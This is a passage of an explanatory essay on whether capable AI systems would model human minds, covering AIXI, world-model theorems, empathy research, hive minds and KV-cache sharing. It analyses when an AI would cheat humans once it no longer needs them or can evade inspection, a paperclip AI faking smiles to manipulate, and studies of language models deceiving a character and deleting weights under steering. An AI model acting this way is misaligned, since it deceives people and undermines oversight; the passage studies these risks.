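AIXI has more trouble with another AIXI than with a human. Meulemans and colleagues explain why:

1. AIXI considers only environments that a program can generate, in the sense that the program can approach the right probabilities from below.
2. AIXI's own choices depend on all of these programs at once, and no program can generate its choices in that sense.
3. An environment that contains a second AIXI includes the second one's choices, so it is not among the environments that the first can consider.
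4. The second AIXI has the same problem with the first.
5. The guarantee of good prediction applies only if the true environment is among those considered, so neither agent has it.

They might still predict each other well by luck, but nothing ensures it.

Adding the missing agent to the list doesn't help. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a list of strategies the other might use, and each works out the best response to their list. If Ann's best response isn't on Bob's list, he can add it. But that changes his beliefs and therefore his own best response, which may no longer be on Ann's list. If she adds it, her best response changes too, and Bob has to update his list again.

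This is the grain-of-truth problem. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, trace the condition behind it to the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer proved that players of an infinitely repeated game come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium if each player gives some positive probability to the strategies the others actually use (the "grain of truth") and responds optimally to its own beliefs. In an approximate Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount by changing only its own strategy.

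A small set of strategies can meet the condition. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose they play it repeatedly, and each believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed round, which may never come, or until somebody defects, and then defect for ever. The best response is a strategy of the same kind, so both players have a grain of truth. They end up either cooperating for ever or defecting for ever from some round on. But if they also consider "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, the best response falls outside the set. Leike and colleagues call this typical, because an agent that plans against every member of a set usually has to be more powerful than any of them. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009)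 had already listed the search for a large set without this defect.

### The repair by reflective oracles

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. Leike and colleagues use one that answers whether a given program will output 1 with probability greater than some number p. The program may consult the same oracle. This seems to create a paradox, because a program could query the oracle about whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then output the less likely one.

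A reflective oracle avoids this by answering at random in borderline cases. If it gives each answer half the time, the contrary program's probability of outputting 1 is neither above nor below one half, so neither answer is wrong.

Leike and colleagues used such an oracle to construct a set that contains every computable strategy and the optimal strategies of agents that hold beliefs over the whole set. An agent can then consider an environment that contains another agent as capable as itself. They also showed that a program can approximate one such oracle ever more closely, although nobody can tell how close it has come. If the agents know the game and know that the others reason in this way, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies and the agents approach equilibrium.

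If the players don't know the game, they may never learn to play it well. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. If the first repeatedly plays heads, heads, tails and the second always plays heads, the first wins two thirds of the rounds. The second could win every round by playing tails, tails, heads, and the first could win every round by always playing heads. But if each starts out nearly certain that any change of routine will bring zero reward forever, neither will try one and find out it was wrong. A machine with a similar belief about answering people might never discover that answering helps.

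Agents that explore more do better. One way to explore is Thompson sampling, where an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and colleagues proved that these agents come to play approximate equilibria in any computable environment, even one they don't know at the start. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) continues this work and adds an agent with consistent beliefs about its own strategy. However, players can be in equilibrium without cooperating, such as when both always defect.

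AIXI mainly has trouble predicting its equals, rather than humans. If a computer could simulate people, AIXI's list of programs includes them from the start, and it needs no oracle to predict them. AIXI can learn to predict strangers much weaker than itself and loses its guarantee only when it meets a peer, so people would become equally difficult only if they got their decisions from another AIXI. This is nearly the opposite of what the argument about machines supposes, which is that a mind learns to model others by living among its peers and struggles to model strangers.

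Real machines are ordinary programs, so the barrier doesn't literally apply to them, but they probably face a milder version. A machine with an hour to decide cannot fully simulate an equally fast opponent that is spending the same hour simulating it.

### An agent that predicts itself

AIXI models the world but treats its own choices as coming from outside that world. Meulemans and colleagues instead describe an agent that considers possible "universes", each of which generates the agent's actions as well as its observations. Whenever the agent acts, it treats its action as evidence about which universe it is in.

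This matters when the agent meets a copy of itself. In the invented payoffs below, the first number is the agent's and the second is its partner's.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent that treats its partner's choice as fixed will defect, since defecting scores 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. If the agent instead believes that its partner will make the same choice as it does with probability p, it expects 3p from cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p from defecting. Cooperating is then better when p is above 5/7 (about 0.71). If the partner is an exact copy, p = 1, so the agent expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

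People have long disagreed about whether this reasoning is sound. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because the agent's choice has no effect on what its copy does. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, because it favors the action that would be the best news about the world. Meulemans and colleagues adopt the evidential theory because it allows this route to cooperation, and because today's large AI models also estimate what tends to follow what and don't easily allow for causal interventions. They prove that their agents come close to an equilibrium in which each responds optimally to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar it is to the others. As with AIXI, this requires a grain of truth, a requirement they meet with reflective oracles or their own new construction.

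Similarity gives a machine much less reason to cooperate with a human than with a copy of itself. Meulemans and colleagues mention that agents can be similar because they share an origin, as when several AIs run on the same base model, or because they separately arrive at similar solutions to similar problems. A human and a machine may be somewhat alike in the second way. The paper also proves that, under Solomonoff's weighting, an agent's own strategy always carries some information about its environment, because universes with similar agents take fewer bits to describe, but the amount can be very small. If a person's choice is independent of the machine's, the machine earns more in the table above by defecting, whatever the person is likely to do. Cooperation then depends on more familiar incentives, such as the prospect of dealing with the same person again.

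The agent can also use its model of itself to predict others, which is empathy in Premack and Woodruff's sense. This works best with copies of itself and may mislead it about people until it has seen enough of them to correct the error. Meulemans and colleagues describe the result as "infinite-order theory of mind", because each agent's predictions take account of the other's predictions, which take account of its own, and so on without end. Their proof concerns the accuracy of these predictions and doesn't show that any part of the agent's model represents what somebody else believes.

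### Does a capable agent need a world model?

AIXI has a model of the world by definition. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't need one, because a machine can react to the world directly. If he were right, a capable machine might not represent people at all.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that this is impossible for agents that can pursue a wide enough range of goals. They assume a world with finitely many states, in which every state is reachable from every other, the probabilities never change and the agent sees everything. The agent must be able to pursue goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Then somebody who knows only how the agent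 would act for each goal can estimate P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.007 for goals of 10,001 steps.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. For example, it must try an action 100 times and can aim either for at most r successes or for more than r. Its first move shows which it has chosen. A good agent aims for "more than r" when r is small and switches to "at most r" when r nears the number of successes it should expect. If it switches at about 30, the action's probability of success is about 0.3. Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals. Agents that care only about the next step are an exception,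 since they can be optimal without a world model.

The theorem doesn't extend easily to a world with people in it. People's thoughts are hidden, their habits change, and some changes, such as a death, are irreversible, each of which breaks one of the theorem's assumptions. Even if the theorem did apply, the model it guarantees is a table of probabilities for what follows each action. The table could record that a certain sentence usually gets Mrs Gardner to open the door, yet contain nothing that represents her. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the related point that a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose.

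Richens and colleagues are more optimistic. They note that world models support social cognition and other abilities, and suggest that simple tasks in a world with only one agent could have produced these abilities without a complex society. This would undermine Humphrey's explanation of intelligence, and therefore premise 1. But their theorem doesn't show that a lone agent would model minds. An accurate model of a world without other agents contains none, though it might make other agents easier to learn about later.

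Hidden thoughts may be less of a problem than they seem. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the world, provided that δ is below one half. If the goals refer to hidden states, a capable agent must have information about those states, though it may reach a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the hidden world. A machine whose task is to make Mrs Gardner understand a warning therefore has a reason to learn what goes on in her mind, but a machine that only has to get her to press a button marked "I understand" may not need to.

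## The paperclip maximiser: predicting people without sympathy

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Sympathetic Minds* (2009) describes a paperclip maximiser, an AI that cares only about making paperclips. The essay concludes that this AI would model people carefully, because they can help or hinder paperclip production, but would have no concern for them. Premise 3 seems to imply instead that such an AI would have no motive to represent people. AIXI, by contrast, might fail to represent people because it can predict the world without doing so.

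### Why people feel what others feel

Yudkowsky begins with how humans predict one another. A brain is too complicated for anyone to work out its behaviour from scratch in a lifetime, the way people worked out gravity. But everyone has a brain very like the ones they want to predict, so they can put their own into a similar state and see what it does. Yudkowsky calls this empathy, as Premack and Woodruff did.

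Sympathy goes beyond prediction, as when someone winces because a friend is hurt. Yudkowsky suggests that evolution first favoured this reaction among relatives because the brain could already copy another's state, whereas an abstract wish for relatives to get what they want would have required the brain to define "wanting". Sympathy then spread to allies. Vampire bats share blood, which is a specific form of help, but an animal that feels good whenever its friends do will help them in many ways and so receive more favours in return. The essay offers little evidence for this evolutionary conjecture.

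An AI can instead predict a person by building a separate model of them, using whatever algorithms work best, without changing its own state. Yudkowsky sees no reason for it to risk mixing the two. If the AI never copies people's feelings to predict them, it won't have the empathy that can easily lead to sympathy.

But if brains are too complicated to work out from scratch, the AI needs another source for its model of people. Yudkowsky has in mind an AI that already understands intelligence in the abstract. A less capable one could either learn from plenty of evidence about people, which human writing could supply, or start from its own workings, as people do.

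Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, trained one agent to collect food on a 15-by-15 grid and another to walk to the lower-left edge. A third system, which began as a copy of the food collector, watched the edge-walker alongside a decoy that moved at random. It had to explain what it saw while changing its copied network as little as possible. After 35 episodes it played the edge game far better than a random walker and nearly as well as the agent it had watched, so it had apparently learned which of the two moving objects to imitate.

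This method uses empathy as a starting point but produces a separate model. The experiment had only one decoy and one real agent, everything was visible, and the experimenters chose a starting agent similar in structure to the one it had to predict. The present system only predicts, but Kuhn and colleagues hope eventually to combine the machine's policy with those of the agents around it, so that it acts on their behalf as well as its own.

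### People as machines with levers

Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine being a useful machine with levers, something like a saw. Some levers make the machine produce coins, and others might make it fire a bullet. Its internal state persists, so the operator has to pull the levers in the right order. A paperclip maximiser that still needed humans would see them this way. It would predict how they react to stimuli and do whatever made them well disposed towards it.

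Yudkowsky also writes that the AI models the other mind directly, so the comparison doesn't necessarily mean that the AI, like Dennett's Martians, has no use for the idea of a mind. A person with memories and grudges can fairly be described as a machine whose response depends on everything that has happened to it so far. Whether the AI represents these memories and grudges as beliefs and desires would depend on how much computation that saves.

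Suppose the AI buys wire from a mill, and the manager asks it to stop ordering night shifts because her staff are exhausted. The night shifts add a million paperclips. It expects a 30% chance of a strike if it refuses, and a strike would lose it ten million paperclips. That is an expected loss of three million, so it agrees. The AI recognises that she wants it to stop and that she wants it to see this, and her wish is part of its reason for stopping, which is enough to meet Grice's definition of meaning. If the AI later finds a way to reduce the chance of a strike to 5%, the expected loss falls to half a million and it orders night shifts again, though the staff are just as exhausted.

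An AI like this would have the motive that premise 3 says is missing, and it could take instructions and strike bargains. The danger is that it would understand people but regard them only as means. People might also misunderstand the AI. Yudkowsky notes that it might find it convenient to smile when it made paperclips, to manipulate anyone who thought of it as a friend. People who used their own brains to interpret that smile would wrongly conclude that the AI was happy.

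### What fear of reprisal can achieve

Yudkowsky allows that aliens without sympathy might honour a treaty "for calculated fear of reprisal". The same reasoning applies to an AI that depends on people.

Suppose the AI and humanity play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. The AI gets 3 in each round in which both sides keep the treaty, and 5 in a round in which it cheats while the humans cooperate. The treaty then breaks down for good, and the AI gets 1 in every later round. Let w be the weight it gives to each round relative to the one before. Keeping the treaty is worth

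3 + 3w + 3w² + ... = 3 / (1 − w),

while cheating now is worth

5 + w + w² + ... = 5 + w / (1 − w).

The treaty holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which means that

w ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

If the AI gets b after a breakdown instead of 1, the condition becomes w ≥ 2 / (5 − b).

| AI's payoff per round after breakdown | Weight on the future needed |
|---:|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
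| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | No weight below 1 is enough |

The breakdown payoff measures how well the AI can manage without people. It is low while humans run the mines and power stations, and it rises as the AI acquires its own. At 3, humans have nothing left to withhold. Yudkowsky doubts that aliens would necessarily want to trade with us, since stars and raw materials are much the same everywhere. (People don't trade with ants either, though in that case the obstacle may be that ants can't understand an offer.)

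The AI's weight on the next round has to include the chance that people will still matter then. If an AI valued paperclips equally whenever it made them and expected always to need people, its weight would be close to 1, which would sustain the treaty at any breakdown payoff below 3. If it instead sees a 25% chance in each round that it will stop needing them, and its past conduct will then make no difference, its weight is at most 0.75, and the treaty fails at a breakdown payoff of 2.5. A known date of independence is worse, because the AI would cheat in the last round before that date. Humans who foresaw this would have no reason to cooperate in that round, so the AI would have nothing to lose by cheating one round earlier, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round.

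A good model of people also makes cheating safer. Suppose humans notice a breach only with probability d. Cheating gains the AI 2 immediately and, with probability d, costs it 3 − b in every later round, so the treaty holds if

2 ≤ d(3 − b)w / (1 − w).

With a breakdown payoff of 1, the AI needs a weight on future payoffs of 0.5 if humans notice every breach and 0.8 if they notice one in four. An AI that understands its inspectors will know which breaches they are likely to miss. Humans can therefore strengthen the treaty by inspecting better and by keeping control of something the AI needs.

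Language models don't always calculate like this. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, found that GPT-4o cooperated excessively in standard economic games and responded little to incentives. The reasoning model o3-mini came closer to maximising its payoff. Both models are now old, but the contrast matters because the threat of reprisal has little effect on a system that ignores incentives.

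### Does sympathy arise by itself?

Yudkowsky's AI has no sympathy because nobody gave it any. Beren Millidge argues that some would appear by itself in many learning systems. Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, uses "empathy" for feeling and responding to another's emotions as if they were one's own, which is closer to what Yudkowsky calls sympathy. His argument runs as follows:

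1. A brain receives only a few simple reward signals, such as pain or the taste of food, but it has a very detailed model of the world.
2. It cannot experience every possible situation, so it learns a "reward model" that estimates how rewarding a new or imagined situation would be.
3. Its model of the world represents "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" in similar ways, because storing every concept twice, once for oneself and once for others, would take about twice the space and twice the data.
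4. The reward model therefore treats the two situations similarly, and her pain seems bad too.

Millidge infers that sympathy should be stronger towards beings more like oneself, and that it should be widespread among mammals. He cites experiments in which rats would not pull a lever for food if doing so gave another rat a painful shock. He says the argument doesn't apply to AIXI or similar maximisers, which can evaluate any situation without having to learn its value from experience. He expects these to have a sophisticated theory of mind but no empathy. So he agrees with Yudkowsky about an idealised paperclip maximiser. But a real AI might have to learn from examples which situations are good for making paperclips, and it could then develop some concern for people by accident.

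Steven Byrnes disagrees in *Against empathy-by-default*. An adult who likes tofu won't necessarily like feta, even though they look alike and people eat both with a fork, because they taste different and the brain learns to value them separately. Byrnes eating tofu is also similar to his friend Ahmed eating tofu, but Byrnes's stomach fills only when he eats it himself. A baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing somebody else hugged, but Byrnes thinks the brain would soon correct this mistake because the other person's hug brings the baby no reward.

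A calculation with invented numbers shows how the spillover could appear and then fade. Suppose the reward model adds two numbers, one for "pain" and one for "this is happening to me". Both start at 0, and after each experience the model splits any correction equally between the numbers it has just used. The system's own pain brings a reward of −10, so both numbers become −5. Somebody else's pain uses only the first number, so the model predicts a reward of −5, which is the spillover Millidge describes. When the system then sees another in pain and receives no penalty, the first number returns to 0. Its own next pain changes the numbers to −2.5 and −7.5, so the spillover is now half what it was. Each further pair of experiences halves it again.

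The disagreement is therefore largely about whether something stops the correction. Byrnes accepts that an evolved mechanism could stop it, but he would want to know what it is. The rats' behaviour doesn't settle this, since evolution may have given them a specific drive to avoid hurting each other. An AI might keep some spillover if its training ended before the correction was complete, but that would be luck.

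Byrnes accepts that the *concepts* stay shared, since thinking about Ahmed's tofu involves the same idea of tofu as thinking about one's own. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, found a partly similar pattern in 25 language models. They obtained a "pain direction" for each model by comparing its internal activity on sentences about pain with its activity on sentences about fear, anger and other subjects. They measured how far 420 short conversations moved the model along this direction, in standard deviations from its own average. Insults and other harm aimed at the model scored +0.43, neutral conversations −0.35, and conversations in which the user was suffering −0.60. On the direction for fear, the user's suffering scored higher than harm to the model, at +0.38 compared with +0.16.

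So these models represent a user's distress, but not in the same way as harm to themselves. This is weak evidence for Byrnes's view, because the pain direction is not a learned reward. Tagliabue and colleagues also took their measurements just before the model replied, so the direction may represent the pain of whoever is speaking, not specifically the model's own. Their results do not establish that any model feels pain.

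Cooperation that starts from self-interest might also become a matter of principle over time. In the comments on Byrnes's essay, Matthew Barnett suggests that people in a society with working laws learn that hurting others rarely benefits them, and come to see it as wrong in itself, so they don't turn on one another as soon as circumstances change. Byrnes replies that people don't turn every useful habit into a moral rule. Using a bookmark is usually sensible, for example, but people will stop if the book is too fragile. He thinks humans also have an innate drive to follow the norms of people they admire. If he is right, an AI without that drive could keep a treaty for a century out of prudence and still abandon it once it no longer needed people.

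### Training a model to treat Bob like itself

Designers could try to create the overlap between self and other. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) describes doing this to reduce deception. The researchers told a language model that it was in a house with a burglar called Bob, that both of them wanted to steal an expensive object, and that only the model knew which room held it. Bob then asked which room it was. The researchers counted it as deception if the model sent him to the room with a cheap object.

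Carauleanu and colleagues trained the models on pairs of sentences that differed only in whom they were about. In one sentence, "you" plan to steal the object and must suggest a room to yourself. In the other, Bob plans to steal it and the model must suggest a room to Bob. The training reduced the squared difference between the model's internal activity on the two sentences at a single layer. The researchers repeated the training with five random seeds and tested each model on 250 new versions of the scenario.

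| | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 27B | CalmeRys 78B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deceived Bob before training | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Deceived Bob when asked to be honest | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Deceived Bob after training | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| Deceived Bob in a different story, a treasure hunt, after training | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Knew where Bob thought an object was, after training | 100% | 100% | 95.2% |

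Before training, all three models deceived Bob almost every time in the treasure hunt, so the effect of training generalised well in the two larger models but hardly at all in Mistral. Scores on a general test of conversation stayed about the same for Mistral and fell by about 5% for the others. The abstract of a workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* gives a different fall for Mistral, from 95.2% to 15.9%, so its rate of deception before training may depend on details of the set-up.

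Carauleanu and colleagues also trained a simulated agent that earned reward by luring a "colour-blind" partner towards a false goal. After overlap training, the agent behaved much like one that had never had this incentive, even though it could still earn the reward for luring.

These effects are large, but they may not show concern for Bob. A model whose goal is to get the expensive object would direct itself to the right room. If training makes it process Bob's question as though it were its own, it will give Bob the same answer, which happens to be honest. A case in which Bob wanted the cheap object would help separate the two explanations, because a model that answered for itself would then send him to the wrong room. Kuhn and colleagues criticise the method as mainly driven by intuition and point out that it depends on correctly finding the network's representations of self and other.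 The word "you" in a prompt may not pick out whatever a model uses to represent itself.

This method also conflicts with communication. A model has to represent Bob as lacking information that it has, whether it wants to deceive him or tell him something useful. A machine that made no distinction between itself and other people would assume that everyone already knew what it knew, so it would fail the false-belief test and have no reason to send messages. If the training went far enough, it would produce the machine that premise 3 describes.

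It didn't go nearly that far in the experiment. The last row of the table comes from a story in which the model and Bob have seen the same object in different places, and the model has to report where Bob thinks it is. Only the largest model got worse at this, and only slightly, though its deception also fell the most. Carauleanu and colleagues recognise the risk and propose adding a training term to protect useful distinctions between self and other.

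### Helping requires telling two players apart

Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, looked for shared representations that nobody had trained for directly. Mirror neurons are brain cells that are active both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Wyrick built a simple game in which Frog and Toad lose energy as they cross rough ground. A player with no energy is stuck until it catches a fly or the other player helps, and neither can get far alone. Helping uses one unit of the helper's energy and gives the other player two.

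Wyrick trained small neural networks to choose Frog's best move, using about six million game states that he had labelled with a rule for good play. He counted a unit as mirror-like if its average activity rose both when Frog was in distress and when Toad was. In one network, which chose the labelled move 92% of the time, four of the 17 first-layer units clearly fitted this description. The activity of one of them rose from 0.003 when neither player was in distress to about 0.04 when Toad was, and to 0.13 when both were.

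Wyrick then traced how these units affected the network's choice of move:

| Main input | Move it favoured |
|---|---|
| Mirror-like units | Leap ahead, which protects Frog |
| Units that distinguish Toad's distress from Frog's | Help Toad |
| Both | Help Toad |

So the shared signal alone led to self-protection, and helping depended on units that could tell the players apart. This makes sense, because the right response to distress depends on whose it is. The mirror-like pattern was also strongest early in training and faded as the networks improved, as Byrnes would expect if learning separates self from other.

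The study doesn't support much more than that. The game marks any player in distress with the number 9 and uses lower numbers for other states, so a unit that merely responds to high numbers could count as a mirror neuron. The networks also learned to help because they were trained on labels that showed when to help. Wyrick traced these pathways in only one small network.

Sharing another's distress could make a system more harmful. Tagliabue and colleagues added the pain direction to the internal activity of fine-tuned Qwen models, which then pressed buttons that deleted a user's photos, another model's weights or their own in 51–94% of trials, compared with 0–5% without it. The researchers interpret this mainly as a breakdown in avoiding harm, not an attempt to escape the pain. They induced the state directly, so the result doesn't show that seeing a user suffer would have the same effect.

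A designer can instead make a machine care about others while still modelling them as separate from itself. The agents in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) each keep a model of themselves and a separate model of their partner with the same structure. They evaluate every action from both points of view, weighting their own by 1 − λ and their partner's by λ. A negative λ would represent spite, according to the paper, so the separate model can support hostility as well as concern.

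Applied to the treaty, even a modest positive weight makes a large difference. If the AI cheats while humans cooperate, it gets 5 and they get 0, which it values at 5(1 − λ). Keeping the treaty gives both sides 3. The AI therefore prefers to cooperate with cooperating humans if λ is at least 0.4, even if there is only one round and nobody can punish it. With λ = 0.2 it still needs some fear of reprisal, but less. Suppose a breakdown leaves the AI with 3 and humans with 1, so that fear alone could never sustain the treaty. The AI now values cheating at 4, cooperation at 3 and breakdown at 2.6, and the treaty holds if

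w ≥ (4 − 3) / (4 − 2.6) ≈ 0.71.

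## Hive minds and copies of one model: intelligence without separate individuals

Unlike the paperclip maximiser, the Formics, an insect-like species in Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game* (1985), don't realise that each human has a separate mind until they have killed a great many people. A Formic queen controls her workers' bodies with her mind, instantly and over any distance, so the species has never needed a language. Losing a few workers is a minor matter to her, and only the death of a queen would count as murder. Once the Formics understand that humans are different, they stop attacking, but they have no way to tell humans this, and humanity sends a fleet to destroy their home world.

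The story illustrates the argument about machines well, because most of the horror comes from a mistake about what humans are and not from a wish to harm them. But it conveniently assumes that the link between queen and worker has no delay and loses nothing, so a worker never knows anything that its queen doesn't. It also has the Formics assume that other species are built the same way.

That assumption is a form of mind modelling. The Formics use empathy, but it misleads them about how many minds they face. This alone wouldn't make communication impossible, because Premise 4 doesn't require a receiver to count the senders correctly. A hive that took humanity for one mind could still recognise a message from it.

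The Formics also learn. Before their world is destroyed, they build a physical copy of a scene from a computer game that Ender, the hero, used to play. He recognises it, works out that they meant it for him, and finds the cocoon of a surviving queen there. This meets Grice's definition of communicative intention, so in the novel a mind without language does eventually send a human a message.

### Insect colonies

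Real ant colonies have no ruling mind like Card's queen. *Can Social Insects Have a Civilization?* (2015), by the science writer Michael Chorost, describes how they manage without one. An ant that finds food lays a scent trail on its way back to the nest. Other workers follow the trail and add to it. Once the food has gone, returning ants stop laying scent, the trail evaporates and the workers go elsewhere. Some ants also bring home information about a rival colony's strength, which they probably judge by how often they meet its soldiers.

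No ant needs to represent what another ant knows, because the information is in the trail and any worker that finds it responds in much the same way. But a colony can use such signals for only a few purposes. A honeybee, for example, can indicate where food is, but it can't ask a human to move the food closer.

Chorost argues that a colony like this could never develop language. A speaker has to remember a large vocabulary, who it is talking to and what has already happened, and an individual insect's brain is too small for that. The colony as a whole can't remember these things either, because its shared memory is stored in scent and disappears when the scent does.

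Chorost then imagines how evolution might get round the problem. In some species the larvae digest food for the adults, acting as the colony's stomach. If larvae in neighbouring cells touched feet and antennae, they could exchange chemical signals about digestion, and over many generations they might evolve into the colony's brain. He sets this on a planet where very hot and very cold regions lie close together, so colonies gain by trading water for nectar or nectar for fungus. Their signals about these trades gradually become a language.

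He claims only that this is possible. His argument about memory is also open to doubt, since a colony might store information in something more durable than scent, as people do in writing. Among his insects, language develops between colonies, which have different goods and information, rather than within a colony to help its members work together. On this account, even a hive mind would learn to talk by living among other hive minds, as premise 1 suggests.

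*Writing a Social Insect Civilization* (2025) describes a novel Chorost had written about such creatures. He thought Card's central queen was "cheating", so no single insect in his hives has a language or much consciousness. The hives use captive mammals as hands, but these mammals have their own minds and sometimes disagree with the hive. The hives' grammar marks whether the listener is a part or a whole, which makes humans hard to address because they look like hands but talk like wholes. A hive attacks a team of scientists when they give it an answer it doesn't understand.

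These hives have language and peers, but they still can't tell what a person is. Fiction can't show how likely this is, but it suggests that life among other minds may not prepare a creature to understand minds that are divided differently. Chorost also had trouble inventing a reason for his hives and humans to deal with each other. He rejected war and trade partly because species need to be fairly similar to have anything to fight over or exchange.

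### What copies of a model share

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them. Training sets the weights, which store information and shape how the model tends to behave. A company can load the same weights onto thousands of computers, and every copy will have the same stored information and tendencies.

Each copy also has a context, which is the text it is working with, including its instructions, the conversation so far and anything it has looked up. Copies don't normally share their contexts, and ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so what one copy reads doesn't reach the others unless something passes it on. Formic workers share their queen's current thoughts, whereas copies of a model share the same training but have no access to one another's current thoughts.

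Suppose one copy manages a woman's calendar and another buys her train tickets. The first reads an email moving her meeting in Leeds from Tuesday to Thursday. The second would have understood the email in the same way, but it hasn't seen it, and it buys a ticket for Tuesday. To foresee this, the first copy has to represent the second as believing something false, just as a child does with Sally and her marble. Empathy should work unusually well here, because the first copy can ask what it would do itself with the other's instructions, as long as it leaves out the email. (The difficulty that AIXI has with its equals doesn't arise, because the second copy isn't trying to predict the first.)

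Copies can also pool what they learn. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, considers this a major advantage of digital minds over biological ones. Each copy can study different material and calculate how its weights should change to fit it. If the copies average these changes and all apply the result, each benefits from what the others studied. People can't do this, because no two brains have the same connections. A teacher has to put what she knows into sentences, and her pupil has to learn from those.

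A model with 100 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, contains 1.6 trillion bits, and a single update may change all of its weights. If a sentence carries about 100 bits, sending that many bits would take roughly 16 billion sentences. This exaggerates the advantage of sharing weights over using sentences, since much of an update may contain nothing useful, but the difference is still very large.

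Pooling weights is a poor way to pass on news, however. Someone could retrain the ticket-buying copy until it knew that the meeting was on Thursday, but sending it a sentence would take far less effort, and the retraining would have to be repeated if the meeting moved again.

### Exchanging internal states instead of text

One copy can share information faster by passing part of its working memory to another copy. As a model reads, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each piece of text at each layer. When it writes, it uses the values whose keys best match what it needs. This store is called the KV cache, and researchers have begun to pass it between models in place of text.

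The numbers in a cache depend on the weights that produced them. According to *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), copies of one model can use each other's caches directly, while different models generally need to convert them. *Agent Primitives* (2026) restricts its experiments to copies for this reason. *KVMARK* (2026) describes a system called LatentMAS, in which one agent passes its entire cache to the next, which continues as if it had produced the contents itself.

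*Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (Deng, Liu and Zhu, 2026) measured how much one copy can learn from another in this way, using two copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. One copy read a passage that contained the answer to a question, and the other read the same passage with the answer blanked out. On its own, the second copy answered 18% of the questions correctly, compared with 66.5% when it read the full passage. When it could use the first copy's cache alongside its own, through a small trained adapter, it did as well as if it had read the full passage. Even without the adapter, it improved considerably.

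Overwriting the receiver's cache didn't work. Even when Deng and colleagues replaced its keys with the most similar ones that the same model had produced on other texts, the receiver got every question wrong. Sharing between different families of models left the receiver no better off than it was alone. So having the same weights helps a great deal, but the receiver does best when it keeps its own cache and adds the other copy's to it.

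Other researchers have had more success with different models. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) trains a converter that translates one model's cache for another and merges the two caches. *Think Before You Speak* (Khare, 2026) combines caches without any training. Fu and colleagues' method requires both models to read the same text, so *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) uses a much smaller converter that can send a summary of what the receiving model lacks. In the table, "exact match" is the share of answers identical to the correct one, and F1 gives credit for partly correct answers.

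| | Reported accuracy | Speed compared with text |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 6.4–14.2% higher than one model alone, about 3.1–5.4% higher than with text | 2.5 times as fast on average |
| Khare | Up to 8.6 percentage points higher than one model alone | First output up to 12.2 times sooner |
| Rossi and colleagues, where the models had different contexts | F1 up 7.5%, exact match up 23% | 8.5 times as fast |

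Sharing a cache saves time mostly because the models don't have to write messages to each other. In one comparison by Fu and colleagues, two models that communicated in text took 1,596 milliseconds to answer a question, and writing the message took 1,312 of those. With a shared cache, they took 445 milliseconds.

These results don't show that text will soon be replaced. Fu and colleagues' models had at most 14 billion parameters, and Rossi and colleagues describe their experiments as early. Deng and colleagues cite a controlled study in which exchanging internal states performed as well as text but never better, and another in which agents could appear to communicate while the channel carried little information. They also write that every deployed system of this kind still uses text.

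If the method spreads, it will weaken premise 4. A copy that receives another's cache doesn't have to recognise it as a message, because it treats the contents as something it has already read. But it loses the chance to consider whether the source was mistaken or dishonest. *KVMARK* proposes a watermark that would reveal whether anyone had tampered with a cache on its way to the receiver, and a system that needs to know where its memories came from can't treat all of them as its own.

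### Does a model know what its copy needs to be told?

As long as copies communicate in text, each has to judge what the others already know. Mukherjee and Chang (2024), in *Silico-centric Theory of Mind*, tested this with GPT-4-Turbo. The task was to decide whether another AI would benefit from advice before taking the Strange Stories test, in which people explain, for instance, why a character says something untrue. Each of 250 trials used nine separate instances of the model:

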